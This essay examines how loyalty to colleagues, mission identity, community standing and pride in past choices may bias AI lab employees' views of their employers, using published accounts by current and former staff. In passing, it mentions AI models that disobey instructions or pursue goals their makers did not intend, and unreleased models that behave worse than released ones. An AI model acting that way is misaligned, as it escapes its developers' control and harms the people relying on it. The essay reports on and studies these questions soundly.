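# How loyalty, identity and reputation affect what AI lab employees believe about their employer

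## What employees stand to lose besides pay

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Many people who work at these companies believe that the technology could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Many also believe that their own company makes such a catastrophe less likely. Journalists, politicians and job applicants rely on what these employees say, because few outsiders can see inside the companies. How much to rely on them depends partly on what an employee would lose by concluding the opposite. Besides salary and shares, an employee could lose friends, a sense of purpose, the respect of peers and a comfortable view of their own past.

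The labs have close ties to the safety community, a loose network of researchers, funders, forums and organisations concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation in that community, discloses one such tie. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. People also move between the labs and the wider community for work. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the examples of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI before taking a senior post at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic's chief executive,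 Dario Amodei, counts the company among "safety advocates", and Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* introduces it as "an AI safety and research company". A safety-minded employee therefore answers to both colleagues and the wider community, and many people in the two groups know each other.

People who fear powerful AI but take jobs building it usually justify the choice by arguing that someone will build it anyway. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls the company's position "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the front than to leave that place to others. Commercial success then becomes part of the mission, because revenue pays for research on the strongest models and brings influence over policy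 and industry norms. Zarkesh (2026), who quit Anthropic partly over doubts about its effect on the world, still calls the founding premise sincere in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*.

According to 80,000 Hours, people inside a leading AI company might get stronger models to study, more computing power and better collaborators, and a careful company might set an example. Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, a commitment to add safeguards as its models grew more capable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced comparable documents within about a year.

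The bet can fail in several ways. Powerful AI might not arrive as soon without the extra competitor, and a careful lab might grow less careful as it competes. 80,000 Hours thinks some lab jobs are among the most useful anywhere, but it also thinks the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies probably speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. It advises readers to avoid those roles unless they have great trust in the leadership. No experiment can show whether the bet is right, because nobody can rerun the decade without Anthropic. Honest people can reach either conclusion, so factors other than the evidence can easily influence their judgement.

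### Four stakes

An employee could lose something in their relationships with other people, such as friendship or respect (a social stake), or something in how they see themselves (an identity stake). Two of the four stakes that matter here are mainly social and two are mainly about identity, though they overlap in practice.

Employees who feel loyal to their colleagues could strain those friendships by saying that the company does harm. The criticism implies that their colleagues contribute to the harm, even though those colleagues are probably kind and work hard for reasons the critic used to share. 80,000 Hours advises lab staff to keep friends outside the company so that they don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on its success. Resigning on principle ends the daily contact with colleagues and could also strain the friendships, because people who stay may take the resignation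 as a judgment of them.

Mission identity is the sense of being someone whose work helps the world through a dangerous period. Nobody else can take it away directly, but an employee might lose it because of an argument or a piece of news. It is also easier to keep after leaving than it seems, because someone who stops believing in the lab can serve the same purpose at a government institute or a non-profit, if they can find such a job and picture themselves in it.

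Standing in the safety community includes respect, trust, invitations, references and the chance of being heard. It outlasts any one job, and wanting to keep it can push a person's beliefs about a lab in either direction. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced his move from the funder to the lab in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), one commenter called him exceptionally thoughtful and felt good about the decision. Another accused him of contorting himself to justify a job he knew, deep down, to be wrong. By the accuser's own count, sixteen readers had voted to disagree with that comment and three to agree, while the vote on Carlsmith's announcement stood at six against three. A person has a reason to think well or badly of the lab depending on which commenter's respect they want.

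Finally, employees stand to lose the belief that their past choices were right. A long-serving employee has given the company years of work, may have turned down other offers, and may have talked friends into joining. Deciding that the company does harm means deciding that all this was a mistake, perhaps a grave one. That hurts even if nobody else knows, and leaving doesn't help much, since leaving for that reason is itself an admission of the mistake. The admission presumably gets harder the longer someone has worked there. Carlsmith wrote that if the job turned out to be a mistake, he hoped simply to say so and leave, but he wrote this before his first day, when that would have been easiest to do.

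| Stake | What the person would lose | Who would take it away | Would leaving the job end the stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to colleagues | Friendship and trust at work | Colleagues | Only partly; the friends are still there, and leaving may itself offend them |
| Mission identity | The sense that one's work does good | The person, on changing their mind | Often, if other work serves the same purpose |
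| Standing in the safety community | Respect, references, a hearing | Peers inside and outside the lab | No |
| Admitting past choices were wrong | Confidence in one's own judgement and decency | The person | No |
| Pay, for comparison | Salary and the value of shares | The company or the market | Salary, yes; shares already held, no |

The last column matters because people who resign give up the salary but may still have most of the other things on the list to protect. They also have a new choice to defend, the decision to leave. Listeners nonetheless tend to assume that someone who has resigned is free to speak their mind.

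### Which beliefs are exposed

The claim that lab employees believe in what they are doing combines at least three beliefs: that AI is dangerous, that their company is better than its rivals (or at least that the world is better off with it than without it), and that their own work there helps. The last two together can be called employer belief. A person can hold almost any combination of the three.

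Carlsmith separates the danger of the technology from the merits of the company and from his own decision to work there. He thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play a serious part in that outcome. He also thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, though he says he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He says the company's overall effect does not settle whether he should work there, because a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm. He thinks some people he knows do so at institutions he rates well below Anthropic.

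These stakes affect some beliefs more than others. At a lab whose leaders warn of catastrophe, an employee doesn't lose friends for fearing AI. The lab's founding premise even depends on that fear, because if AI were safe, there would be no special reason to want careful people building it. So an employee's alarm about AI, even if sincere, is weak evidence that they can judge their employer objectively. It does show that they are willing to say frightening things in public, which deserves some weight.

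This protection has limits. 80,000 Hours warns that someone who joins a lab thinking it takes the risks too lightly may come to take them more lightly too, partly through the influence of the people around them. And some versions of the belief about danger are expensive. "AI is dangerous and careful builders can reduce the danger" sits easily with the job. "AI is so dangerous that nobody should be building it yet" sits much less easily, and an employee who holds it needs a further argument for turning up to work. (Carlsmith comes close to holding it, and has one.)

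### Changed minds, silence and insincerity

An employee who stops criticising the company may have changed their mind, may think the same as before but keep quiet about it, or may now praise the company while privately doubting it. Only the first is a change of belief, but all three look much the same to an outsider, at least for a while.

Carlsmith lists several separate worries about what a lab job might do to someone like him. Working among like-minded people could change his views. Company rules or social pressure could restrict what he says. Even if everyone is honest, the public may read his taking the job as a fuller endorsement of Anthropic than he intends. To address the restriction on speech, he and the company agreed that he would get its approval for public writing about his work there and could otherwise write freely, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself.

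Until May 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry. A rule against such agreements lets people voice criticisms they already have, but it doesn't help those who have stopped seeing anything to criticise.

Loyalty and standing among colleagues first affect what employees say, because colleagues can't resent a doubt that nobody has voiced. But an employee who only privately concludes that the lab is wrong may already lose a sense of mission and have to admit a mistake. Concern for loyalty and standing can also change beliefs indirectly, since hiding an opinion from friends every day is tiring and it is easier to sound convinced when one is.

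### Motivated reasoning and two other explanations

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) gave the account that most later work builds on. People try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can. Bias affects how they gather evidence for that case. For example, they may recall helpful facts more readily than unhelpful ones. Because the resulting case looks reasonable, they think they have been objective.

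In a study by Kunda, people were more skeptical of evidence that threatened them. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risks as serious. Men showed no such difference, though they presumably had much the same prior beliefs about caffeine.

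The heavy coffee drinkers may have been defending their view of themselves as coffee drinkers, rather than a pleasure. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the field, describes this idea as plausible but in need of more research. If it is right, a material interest biases reasoning only to the extent that it affects identity, and the usual ranking of money above belonging as a source of bias would have to be reversed. The review also treats the wish to be accurate and the wish for a particular answer as separate motives that can both be strong at once. An employee's evident sincerity therefore doesn't show that they are unbiased. On Kunda's account, intelligence isn't an obvious safeguard either, since a clever person at a lab that publishes good safety research has plenty of material to build a respectable case for what they want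 to believe.

Pay or selective hiring could also produce the same favourable opinions. When *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* was cross-posted to LessWrong, a forum popular in the safety community, a commenter concerned about the influence of pay asked why Carlsmith would accept shares when his job might require him to judge a model unsafe. 80,000 Hours warns applicants that the companies employ people who already believe in their decisions, so selective hiring could produce these opinions without distorting anyone's judgement.

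Hiring is hard to rule out as an explanation for employees' favorable views of their lab, because they may have held those views before they joined. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people often want their existing beliefs to be true, so a lopsided reading of new evidence may come from either the wish or the earlier belief. A survey showing that lab staff think well of their labs would therefore be almost no help in judging whether their views are distorted. It would be more informative to test whether employees who believed in the company from the start give bad news about it the same weight they would give it if it concerned a rival.

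### Where opinion divides

One view is that a sense of belonging distorts employees' judgement more than money does. Most people know that a salary can bias someone's opinion, and some take precautions, but hardly anyone thinks of affection for a team or pride in past work as a conflict of interest. On this view, outsiders should discount what employees say about their employer even when they are honest and have given their shares away.

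The opposing view is that employees can judge their employer well despite these pressures. They know things outsiders do not, many thought hard about the company before they joined, and some act against their apparent interests. 80,000 Hours reports that current OpenAI staff raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments from it. Dismissing every favourable opinion as bias would also discard much of the best-informed testimony.

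The disagreement depends largely on questions that psychologists have studied in other settings. Does wanting to keep their place in a group change what people believe, or mostly what they are willing to say? Researchers call it identity-protective cognition when this desire steers reasoning. Does loyalty keep critics quiet, or does it give them a reason to speak up? How hard do people defend a choice after giving up a great deal for it? Can employees who know about these pressures correct for them, or does the correction have to come from someone with less to lose?

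## The view that belonging distorts judgement more than money does

Some of the people who argue that belonging biases lab employees more than money does work at a lab, or did until recently. They have lived with both pressures and can describe how friendship and purpose affect judgement from day to day, which outsiders can mostly only guess at.

### Shares compared with surroundings

When Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, a commenter asked why he would accept shares. Carlsmith agreed that they created a real conflict of interest, but said he planned to take them for now. Drake Thomas, who works on Anthropic's pretraining team and owns shares in the company, also answered, speaking for himself. He thought the shares had little effect on his decisions and that the distortions from a person's social and professional surroundings were "vastly larger". He guessed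 that even choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco has at least ten times as much effect as the shares on how someone approaches these questions.

He gave several reasons for thinking the shares mattered little. He had pledged half of them to charity, and the decision had felt easy. When he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, he didn't notice his shares influencing him at all. He thought he would put more effort into reducing his taxes if money influenced him much. He also said that other employees own far more shares than he does and will probably give to causes he likes, so he would have about 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to prosper even if he owned nothing.

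That last reason shows how hard it is to separate money from mission. According to Thomas, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar of shares that early employees donate, on up to half of their holding. Later employees get a smaller match. Employees who give all their shares away no longer gain personally from a higher share price, but they still have a reason to want one, because the good they hope to do depends on the company's success. They can therefore regard the wish as unselfish.

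Another commenter rightly objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences their decisions, so not noticing the influence of money is poor evidence that it has none. Suppose 95% of employees whose shares don't affect their judgement would report noticing no influence, and so would 85% of those whose shares do. An unaffected employee is then only about 1.1 times as likely as an affected one to give that report. This likelihood ratio is so close to 1 that the report should barely change a listener's mind. The numbers are invented, but if Kunda is right that people usually don't notice their own motivated reasoning, the real ratio is probably close to 1 too.

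Thomas accepted that outsiders should find this risk plausible, and he didn't claim to be unbiased. He listed other pressures on his thinking: his social environment, having a secure, high-status job, not wanting to hurt people's feelings or accidentally say something wrong, and the "inner ring dynamics" of being in the know. Most of these resemble the pressures of loyalty and standing. Being in the know is a little different, because an employee who resigns immediately loses access to the company's secrets. Thomas still felt sure that the value of his shares made up a tiny fraction of the total pressure, but he told readers they were entitled not to believe him.

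The objection about unnoticed influences also weakens the other half of his comparison. Someone who notices social pressure but not financial pressure has learned only which is easier to notice, and the financial pressure may still be stronger. Social pressure may also be easier to admit, because an employee at a company that prizes altruism probably loses less respect by admitting to the influence of friends than to that of money. If so, the wish for respect would lead staff to underestimate the effect of their pay.

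A better argument for the view is that colleagues can affect judgement in more ways than shares can. Shares give an employee a reason to prefer one answer. Colleagues do that too, but they also supply much of the evidence, point out weak arguments and show by their reactions which questions are worth asking. An employee who decided to ignore the share price would still hear most of the news about the company from people who work there.

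Even if this is right, it doesn't make shares harmless. One commenter thought the claim about surroundings might well be true, but concluded that employees should both refuse shares and have an explicit plan for dealing with the influence of the people around them.

### How colleagues can wear down a doubt

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) describes how he came to join the company. He held a junior role there in late 2022 and early 2023, when about forty people worked in its office. He had been leaning towards a short contract at OpenAI until one of Anthropic's co-founders told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted the co-founder. Vendrov now thinks this was the moment he decided to join. He seems to have been attracted by closeness to people who knew what was going on, rather than by pay.

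By November he doubted that the company's research on making models helpful, honest and harmless would still work on much more powerful ones. But his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders responded well to criticism, and he knew he had a weakness for grand theories. "I swallow my doubts," he writes. In December a friend told him he was obviously unhappy at Anthropic, and he agreed. His instinct was that the company wasn't doing what mattered, but he couldn't win any of the arguments about it, so he decided he needed to work harder and find stronger evidence.

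Vendrov respects his colleagues, so he treats his disagreement with them as a probable fault in himself. Nobody in this part of the story orders him to keep quiet. His deference can be reasonable. If forty clever people think someone is wrong, that person should consider that the group may be right. But their agreement is weaker evidence if they didn't form their opinions independently. If each pair of opinions has a correlation of 0.5, the average of forty carries only about as much information as the average of two independent ones. People who joined a company because they accepted its founding premise, and then discussed it over lunch for months, are unlikely to have independent opinions about it.

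Vendrov also recalls that at one of those lunches, someone remarked that they were all there because they worried about "x-risk", the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future. A teammate answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. Another time, the company brought in a sushi chef as a surprise. The next day a co-founder wrote to staff that this had made him uncomfortable, because they weren't there to get rich. These incidents suggest that employees were expected to care about the mission and not about money.

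The pledge to give away shares could itself involve social pressure. Before Vendrov joined, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares, and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. He found it slightly unclear whether the job offer depended on his answer, and he agreed to pledge. Such a pledge still reduces an employee's financial interest in the company, but it is weaker evidence about character than a pledge nobody had asked for.

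Employees also depend on their leaders for much of what they know. Thomas thinks it extremely implausible that Anthropic's leaders are working together to deceive the staff about the company's mission, partly because the company employs many of the kind of people who quit OpenAI in protest over such conduct. He worries more that well-meaning leaders might hold biased beliefs about what would serve the mission. They might also report events selectively, in self-serving ways that don't feel like deception to them. An employee could then reason carefully from what the leaders said and still form too favourable a view, without either side lying or thinking about money.

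Strong attachment to a mission also occurs outside Anthropic. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in October 2026, the week after the company fired them from their safety jobs. They said that OpenAI had been "much more than a job" and that its mission had been central to their lives. They had just lost their salaries and were still "immensely proud" to have belonged to the team. Their letter is good evidence of attachment but not of distorted judgement, since they criticised the company in it. They also said that staff had previously been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly.

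### Distortions in safety research

A good opinion of a lab often depends on a good opinion of its safety research. Leo Gao, who posts on LessWrong as leogao, works at OpenAI on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). In August 2026 he argued that the labs' thinking about safety research is "extremely distorted", and he wanted people to consider this before choosing to do such research at a lab. When readers asked for examples, he gave six. He didn't sort them by cause, but some seem to result from ordinary incentives and others from social causes.

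| Distortion that Gao described | Probable source |
|---|---|
| Favouring research that makes models more capable or can go into a product | Work incentives |
| Not thinking too hard about how an approach might eventually fail if it already works | Work incentives, perhaps with some pride in the approach |
| Treating it as good for the company to go faster and win | Social: loyalty and a shared mission |
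| Trusting what one can see much more than abstract arguments | Social: a shared style of thinking |
| Looking for impact in tiny changes to big things rather than in ambitious projects | Both |
| Overrating knowledge inside the labs and dismissing work outside them | Social: standing, and being in the know |

The list only partly supports the view. A researcher whose work is useful for the next product can presumably expect praise and promotion, and promotion usually brings money. These incentives could bias even someone with no affection for the company. Gao also thought that LessWrong's users should trust their eyes a little more, so he regarded that item as a matter of degree. The items about the company winning and the value of inside knowledge fit the view best, because they concern who "we" are and whose opinion counts.

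One participant in the discussion supported the point about inside knowledge with a passage from Daniel Ellsberg, the American defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Ellsberg described how officials change after gaining access to highly secret information. At first they think everyone without it is a fool. After two or three years they learn that it is often wrong and leaves a great deal out. By then they have almost lost the ability to learn from people without access, because they keep wondering what those people would say if they knew the secrets, and eventually stop listening. A participant who said the passage matched their own experience added that the vast majority of lab employees have been at a lab for less than two or three years. If Ellsberg's timetable applies to the labs, most employees haven't yet learned to distrust their inside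 information.

Another participant proposed that employees may think the models they release are very well behaved because they compare them with unreleased models that behave much worse. This explanation involves neither money nor loyalty. If it is right, a model could truly be "our most aligned model to date" and the description could still leave employees with too favourable a view of it.

Gao suggested that outsiders could observe some of the distortion by looking at what typical lab employees predict wrongly. In his experience, they often underpredict both how fast AI capabilities will advance and how alarming alignment failures (cases where a model pursues something its makers didn't intend) will be, and he didn't think this was a coincidence.

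The two errors would support the view to different degrees. People who want to believe that their work is safe might well expect too few alignment failures. Expecting slow progress in capabilities is harder to explain. It might comfort someone who fears what the company is building, but an employee thinking about the value of their shares would have reason to expect fast progress. If lab staff really do underpredict capabilities, simple greed is a poor explanation. But both errors could also occur if people in general expect the near future to look much like the present. Someone made nearly this point in reply to Gao, saying that many people outside the labs also underpredict capabilities. To show that working at a lab causes the errors, someone would have to compare recorded forecasts by lab staff with forecasts by similar people elsewhere.

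Others in the discussion disagreed about how to interpret Gao's claim. One thought distortion was probably much greater inside the labs than outside, but worried that the claim would please LessWrong's users too easily, since lab employees could accuse them of their own biases. Gao agreed that LessWrong had distortions in roughly the opposite direction, but considered it much closer to sane.

### A motive to think badly of rivals

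Thomas and Gao mostly describe pressures to think well of one's own company or its research. Zarkesh describes a pressure to think badly of other companies. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead an internal research infrastructure team and quit about three months before publishing his letter to former colleagues in November 2026. His argument, which he connects with people's altruism rather than their greed, goes roughly as follows:

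1. Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good.
2. Keeping Anthropic ahead is therefore altruistic, and compromises on safety become easier to justify if they keep it ahead.
3. Much of the justification for pushing AI forward rests on distrust of whoever would otherwise lead.
4. The better people at Anthropic think of its rivals, the harder it is to justify Anthropic's own acceleration on safety grounds.
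5. The company and its employees therefore have a motive to go on thinking badly of the rivals.

Whether racing seems worthwhile can depend heavily on an employee's opinion of a rival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing raises the chance that Anthropic leads by 20 percentage points, and that things would go well 80% of the time if it led and 60% of the time if a rival did. Racing then adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome (20% of the 20-point difference). If a faster race also lowers that chance by 2 points because it makes everything more dangerous, racing is still worthwhile. Now suppose the employee learns that the rival is more careful than they thought, and raises their estimate for it from 60% to 75%. The benefit of racing falls to 1 point, which is less than the 2-point loss. The employee's work now seems to do more harm than good, although they have learned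 nothing new about Anthropic.

An employee can therefore protect their belief in their employer without exaggerating how good the employer is, simply by keeping a low opinion of the alternatives. Zarkesh thinks this motive especially affects Anthropic's view of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The same reasoning would apply to staff at other labs who justify their work by distrusting Anthropic. Gao, who singled out Anthropic as especially bad about wanting to win, works for OpenAI, though that doesn't make him wrong.

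As evidence, Zarkesh describes how Anthropic's strategy has changed. He says the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself. He says it also loosened its safety policies, for example by removing a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked falling behind. The justification may have come to cover more the more it was used, but the history would look roughly the same if sensible people had changed their plans as competitors caught up, so it can't show on its own that anyone's reasoning was biased.

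Zarkesh's more distinctive claim in the letter is that people whose identities are rooted in altruism find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He had been proud of his own work, but as he saw Anthropic's competitors come to share many of its concerns, he found it harder to dismiss the possibility that his work had made the world worse. Becoming less cynical about the competitors made him less comfortable with his own conduct. If he is right, people who care more about doing good may have more trouble judging whether they are doing it, because they have more to lose if the answer is no.

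He also says that biases are particularly hard to recognise among intelligent, well-meaning people who share them. He questioned Anthropic's effect on the world while he worked there, but didn't fully appreciate how much motivated reasoning he was doing until he left. He has since had hundreds of conversations with journalists and with people at other labs and in AI safety. He now thinks that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race, and that its hostile views of competitors and of China have made cooperation harder.

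Zarkesh still credits Anthropic with setting a useful example on safety and openness, producing worthwhile alignment research, helping politicians with regulation and making many more people aware of AI's risks. He also praises recent sacrifices that the company made without waiting for its rivals. It brought in external evaluators, delayed its next major training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. These sacrifices count against the strongest form of his argument, because a company that could justify anything to stay ahead wouldn't have made them. They fit a weaker form, in which the motive influences the company's decisions but doesn't determine all of them.

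The argument has other limits. Having a motive to believe something doesn't make it false, and a rival may deserve distrust. Anthropic's case for itself also includes reasons that depend less on its rivals' bad character, such as the chance to study the strongest models and to influence policy. Zarkesh himself no longer thinks the case for the company's existence has to rest on a pessimistic view of its competitors.

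Zarkesh gives an example of how hard it would be to tell bias from good judgement. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text, a measure that labs might use in an agreement to slow down together. He calls this a genuine olive branch, but admits that OpenAI may favour the measure because it would help OpenAI, and that it is only a very rough guide to the harm a model can do. Anthropic employees who opposed the measure would therefore have respectable arguments, whether or not rivalry had led them to look for those arguments. Zarkesh expects that even Anthropic might struggle to separate such arguments from its competitive interests.

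### How far to trust the witnesses

These accounts come from a handful of people who chose to write about their experience. Contented employees may see no reason to write, and unhappy ones may fear the consequences or have signed confidentiality agreements. The small number of accounts is also a problem. Gao surveyed people at a large machine-learning conference about whether they knew the abbreviation AGI (artificial general intelligence), and concluded that one would need about 400 people a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 10 percentage points. He wrote that one could learn almost nothing from ten anecdotes. The same applies to his impression of what typical lab employees predict, unless they differ very greatly from other people.

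Even a bigger sample of personal accounts would not settle what was influencing each person. *Psychological Elitism* (2026), an article about experts who claim to know the unconscious causes of other people's judgements, argues that nobody has a firm standard for identifying those causes. It says that such experts earn deference only by showing that their own reasoning is free of the distortions they find in others. Critics of lab employees rarely try to show this. Thomas, Vendrov and Zarkesh avoid part of the difficulty by describing their own biases, but people have no sure way to measure their own biases either.

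Memory and hindsight also make Vendrov's account less reliable. He warns that he wrote little down at the time, that he remembers emotionally intense moments best, and that he is describing one junior employee's experience, not what Anthropic is like. Readers also know that he came to doubt the company, which makes each doubt he suppressed look like a mistake. An employee whose doubts turned out to be unfounded might have remembered the same weeks as the time they learned to listen.

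Zarkesh may have seen his biases more clearly because he had left the people who shared them. But he then spent three months talking to new people, some of whom would have welcomed his criticisms, and people who quit also have a reason to believe they were right to. If surroundings shape belief, his move was likely to change his mind whether his new opinion was better or worse than the old one.

None of the accounts compares people who differ only in their social ties or only in their financial stake, so they can't establish that belonging matters more than money. Such a comparison is possible, because many friends and housemates of lab employees move in the same circles and hear the same arguments but own no shares. If belonging matters most, their opinion of the lab should be nearly as favourable as the employees', and it should change when they move away.

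## The view that employees can judge well despite these stakes

Much of the evidence that working at a lab distorts judgement comes from current employees, such as Thomas and Gao, and from former ones. If the pressures blinded everyone, nobody inside could describe them. Those who defend employees' judgement can also point to people who prepared for the pressures before joining, and to staff who disagree in public. They can add that critics have identities to protect too, and that loyalty to a group sometimes improves judgement.

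### Preparing for the influence of the job

Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He himself published the main argument against the job, which is that writing better instructions won't help much if most of the danger comes from models that disobey their instructions. He gave this argument some weight but still thought the work worth trying, partly because a model that faithfully follows badly chosen instructions could also cause a catastrophe, and partly because the work suited him unusually well.

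Carlsmith judged Anthropic by picturing the AI industry with and without it, and he felt worse about the version without it. He noted that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, which matters because the company employs so many safety-minded people. He thought that gathering them in one place could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticise Anthropic, and he admitted that he was adding to the problem.

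He also criticised the company for having used secret agreements that stopped former staff from disparaging it, a practice it has since ended. He wrote that no company, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan for safely building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that the benefits didn't currently justify the risk. He thought the only viable justification for trying was that someone else might build it anyway.

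His main worry about his own judgement was that a lab can be an echo chamber and that people readily absorb the opinions around them. He had already published many of his core views about AI, so he and his readers can compare his later views with those. He planned to stay in touch with people who held a range of opinions, and to arrange his spending so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or cope with a fall in the value of its shares.

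Carlsmith refused to promise that he would learn nothing that moved him closer to his colleagues' views, because he didn't think he had strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions. This seems right, since someone who kept such a promise would have to ignore good evidence whenever it supported what their colleagues thought. The drawback is that if he comes to agree with his colleagues, readers will be able to tell from his old essays that he changed his mind, but not whether evidence or his colleagues' influence changed it.

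He also said he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wanted. Readers can partly check this, since they can see what he publishes. It is much harder to check whether the job has turned out to be wrong, since he has to notice this himself, with judgement that the job may have altered. He expected that if he left, it would most likely be for more useful work elsewhere, and he said he would spend only limited energy reconsidering whether to stay. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. He didn't specify in his post what conditions would make that a good idea, and a reader asked him about them.

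Even if all these precautions work, a more general objection remains. One commenter posted an automated review of Carlsmith's post, which praised his openness but found that he had paid too little attention to the possibility that rationalisation leads many safety-minded researchers to the same justification for joining labs they consider dangerous. This objection can apply even if nobody finds a mistake in any individual's reasoning. If ninety-five out of a hundred thoughtful people with offers from a lab conclude that they should accept, a listener might suspect that the offers influenced them, more so than if only forty do. But the people who publish explanations are the ones who accept, so the explanations alone can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

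Carlsmith's published views are a useful record of what he thought before he worked at Anthropic, but he already had friends and other connections there when he formed them. A co-founder of his previous employer is married to Anthropic's president. When he explained why someone might be right to work at Anthropic, he gave two people he knew there as examples.

Employees who want to manage their stakes also need to know realistically how their company could go wrong. Besides self-serving reports by well-meaning leaders, Thomas listed other failures he finds likelier than coordinated deceit. Staff who care less about the mission might act without enough oversight, decision-makers might not consider the consequences, and some tasks might get dropped. He suggested that employees ask whom they can trust to run a project well, which biases persist in which part of the organisation, and whether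 the failures are bad enough that their contribution to the company does more harm than good.

Employees are much better placed than outsiders to answer most of these questions, because they can watch how particular people behave. The questions are also more useful than asking whether the leaders are secretly lying, since an employee could confidently answer no to that and stop worrying. An objection is that loyalty and pride most affect how employees answer the last question, about their own contribution, and that asking it regularly doesn't ensure a fair answer. Thomas wanted outside critics to propose answers too.

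### Employees who disagree in public

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic had but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called accepting this race a "hubristic gamble" and asked researchers at other labs whether they should keep their heads down because it was happening anyway.

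Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that quitting cost him his first Anthropic shares, which he would have received two months later. He still owned shares in OpenAI, the other company he had just accused. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was leaving the industry.

Some of Coxon's former colleagues supported him while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI behave as intended, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, also wrote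 in support, speaking for himself. Marks said that AI developers had no reliable way to align their systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. He also said that more senior employees were more worried.

That last remark counts against the view that stakes distort every belief an employee holds. If they did, senior staff should be the least worried, since they presumably own the most shares and have the most years of work to defend. Hubinger's estimate doesn't suggest complacency either. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but Hubinger's figure is certainly not lower.

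A much larger group, drawn from several labs, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July 2026. The letter was about the possibility that AI will soon automate AI research and that progress will then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. These tools would make it possible to slow down later, but the letter didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by September, according to Nolan.

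The best reply is that most of these statements are about the danger of AI, and an employee can think AI is extremely dangerous without thinking any worse of their employer. Hubinger wrote in the same exchange that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". According to The Rundown's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he also clarified that he considered today's models low risk. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. That fear is close to Anthropic's own reason for existing, though commercial pressure is a less flattering motive.

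The letter required even less disagreement with management. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, and its signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that five of Anthropic's seven co-founders signed. The letter attributes the difficulty of slowing down to competition between companies and countries, and doesn't accuse any particular company of behaving badly. An employee with complete faith in Anthropic could sign as comfortably as one with serious doubts, so a signature reveals barely anything about which view an employee holds. Gao signed too, and in a personal comment he called the race "deadly" and said no individual actor was willing to stop alone. Someone who believes this could conclude that their employer has no good alternative to racing.

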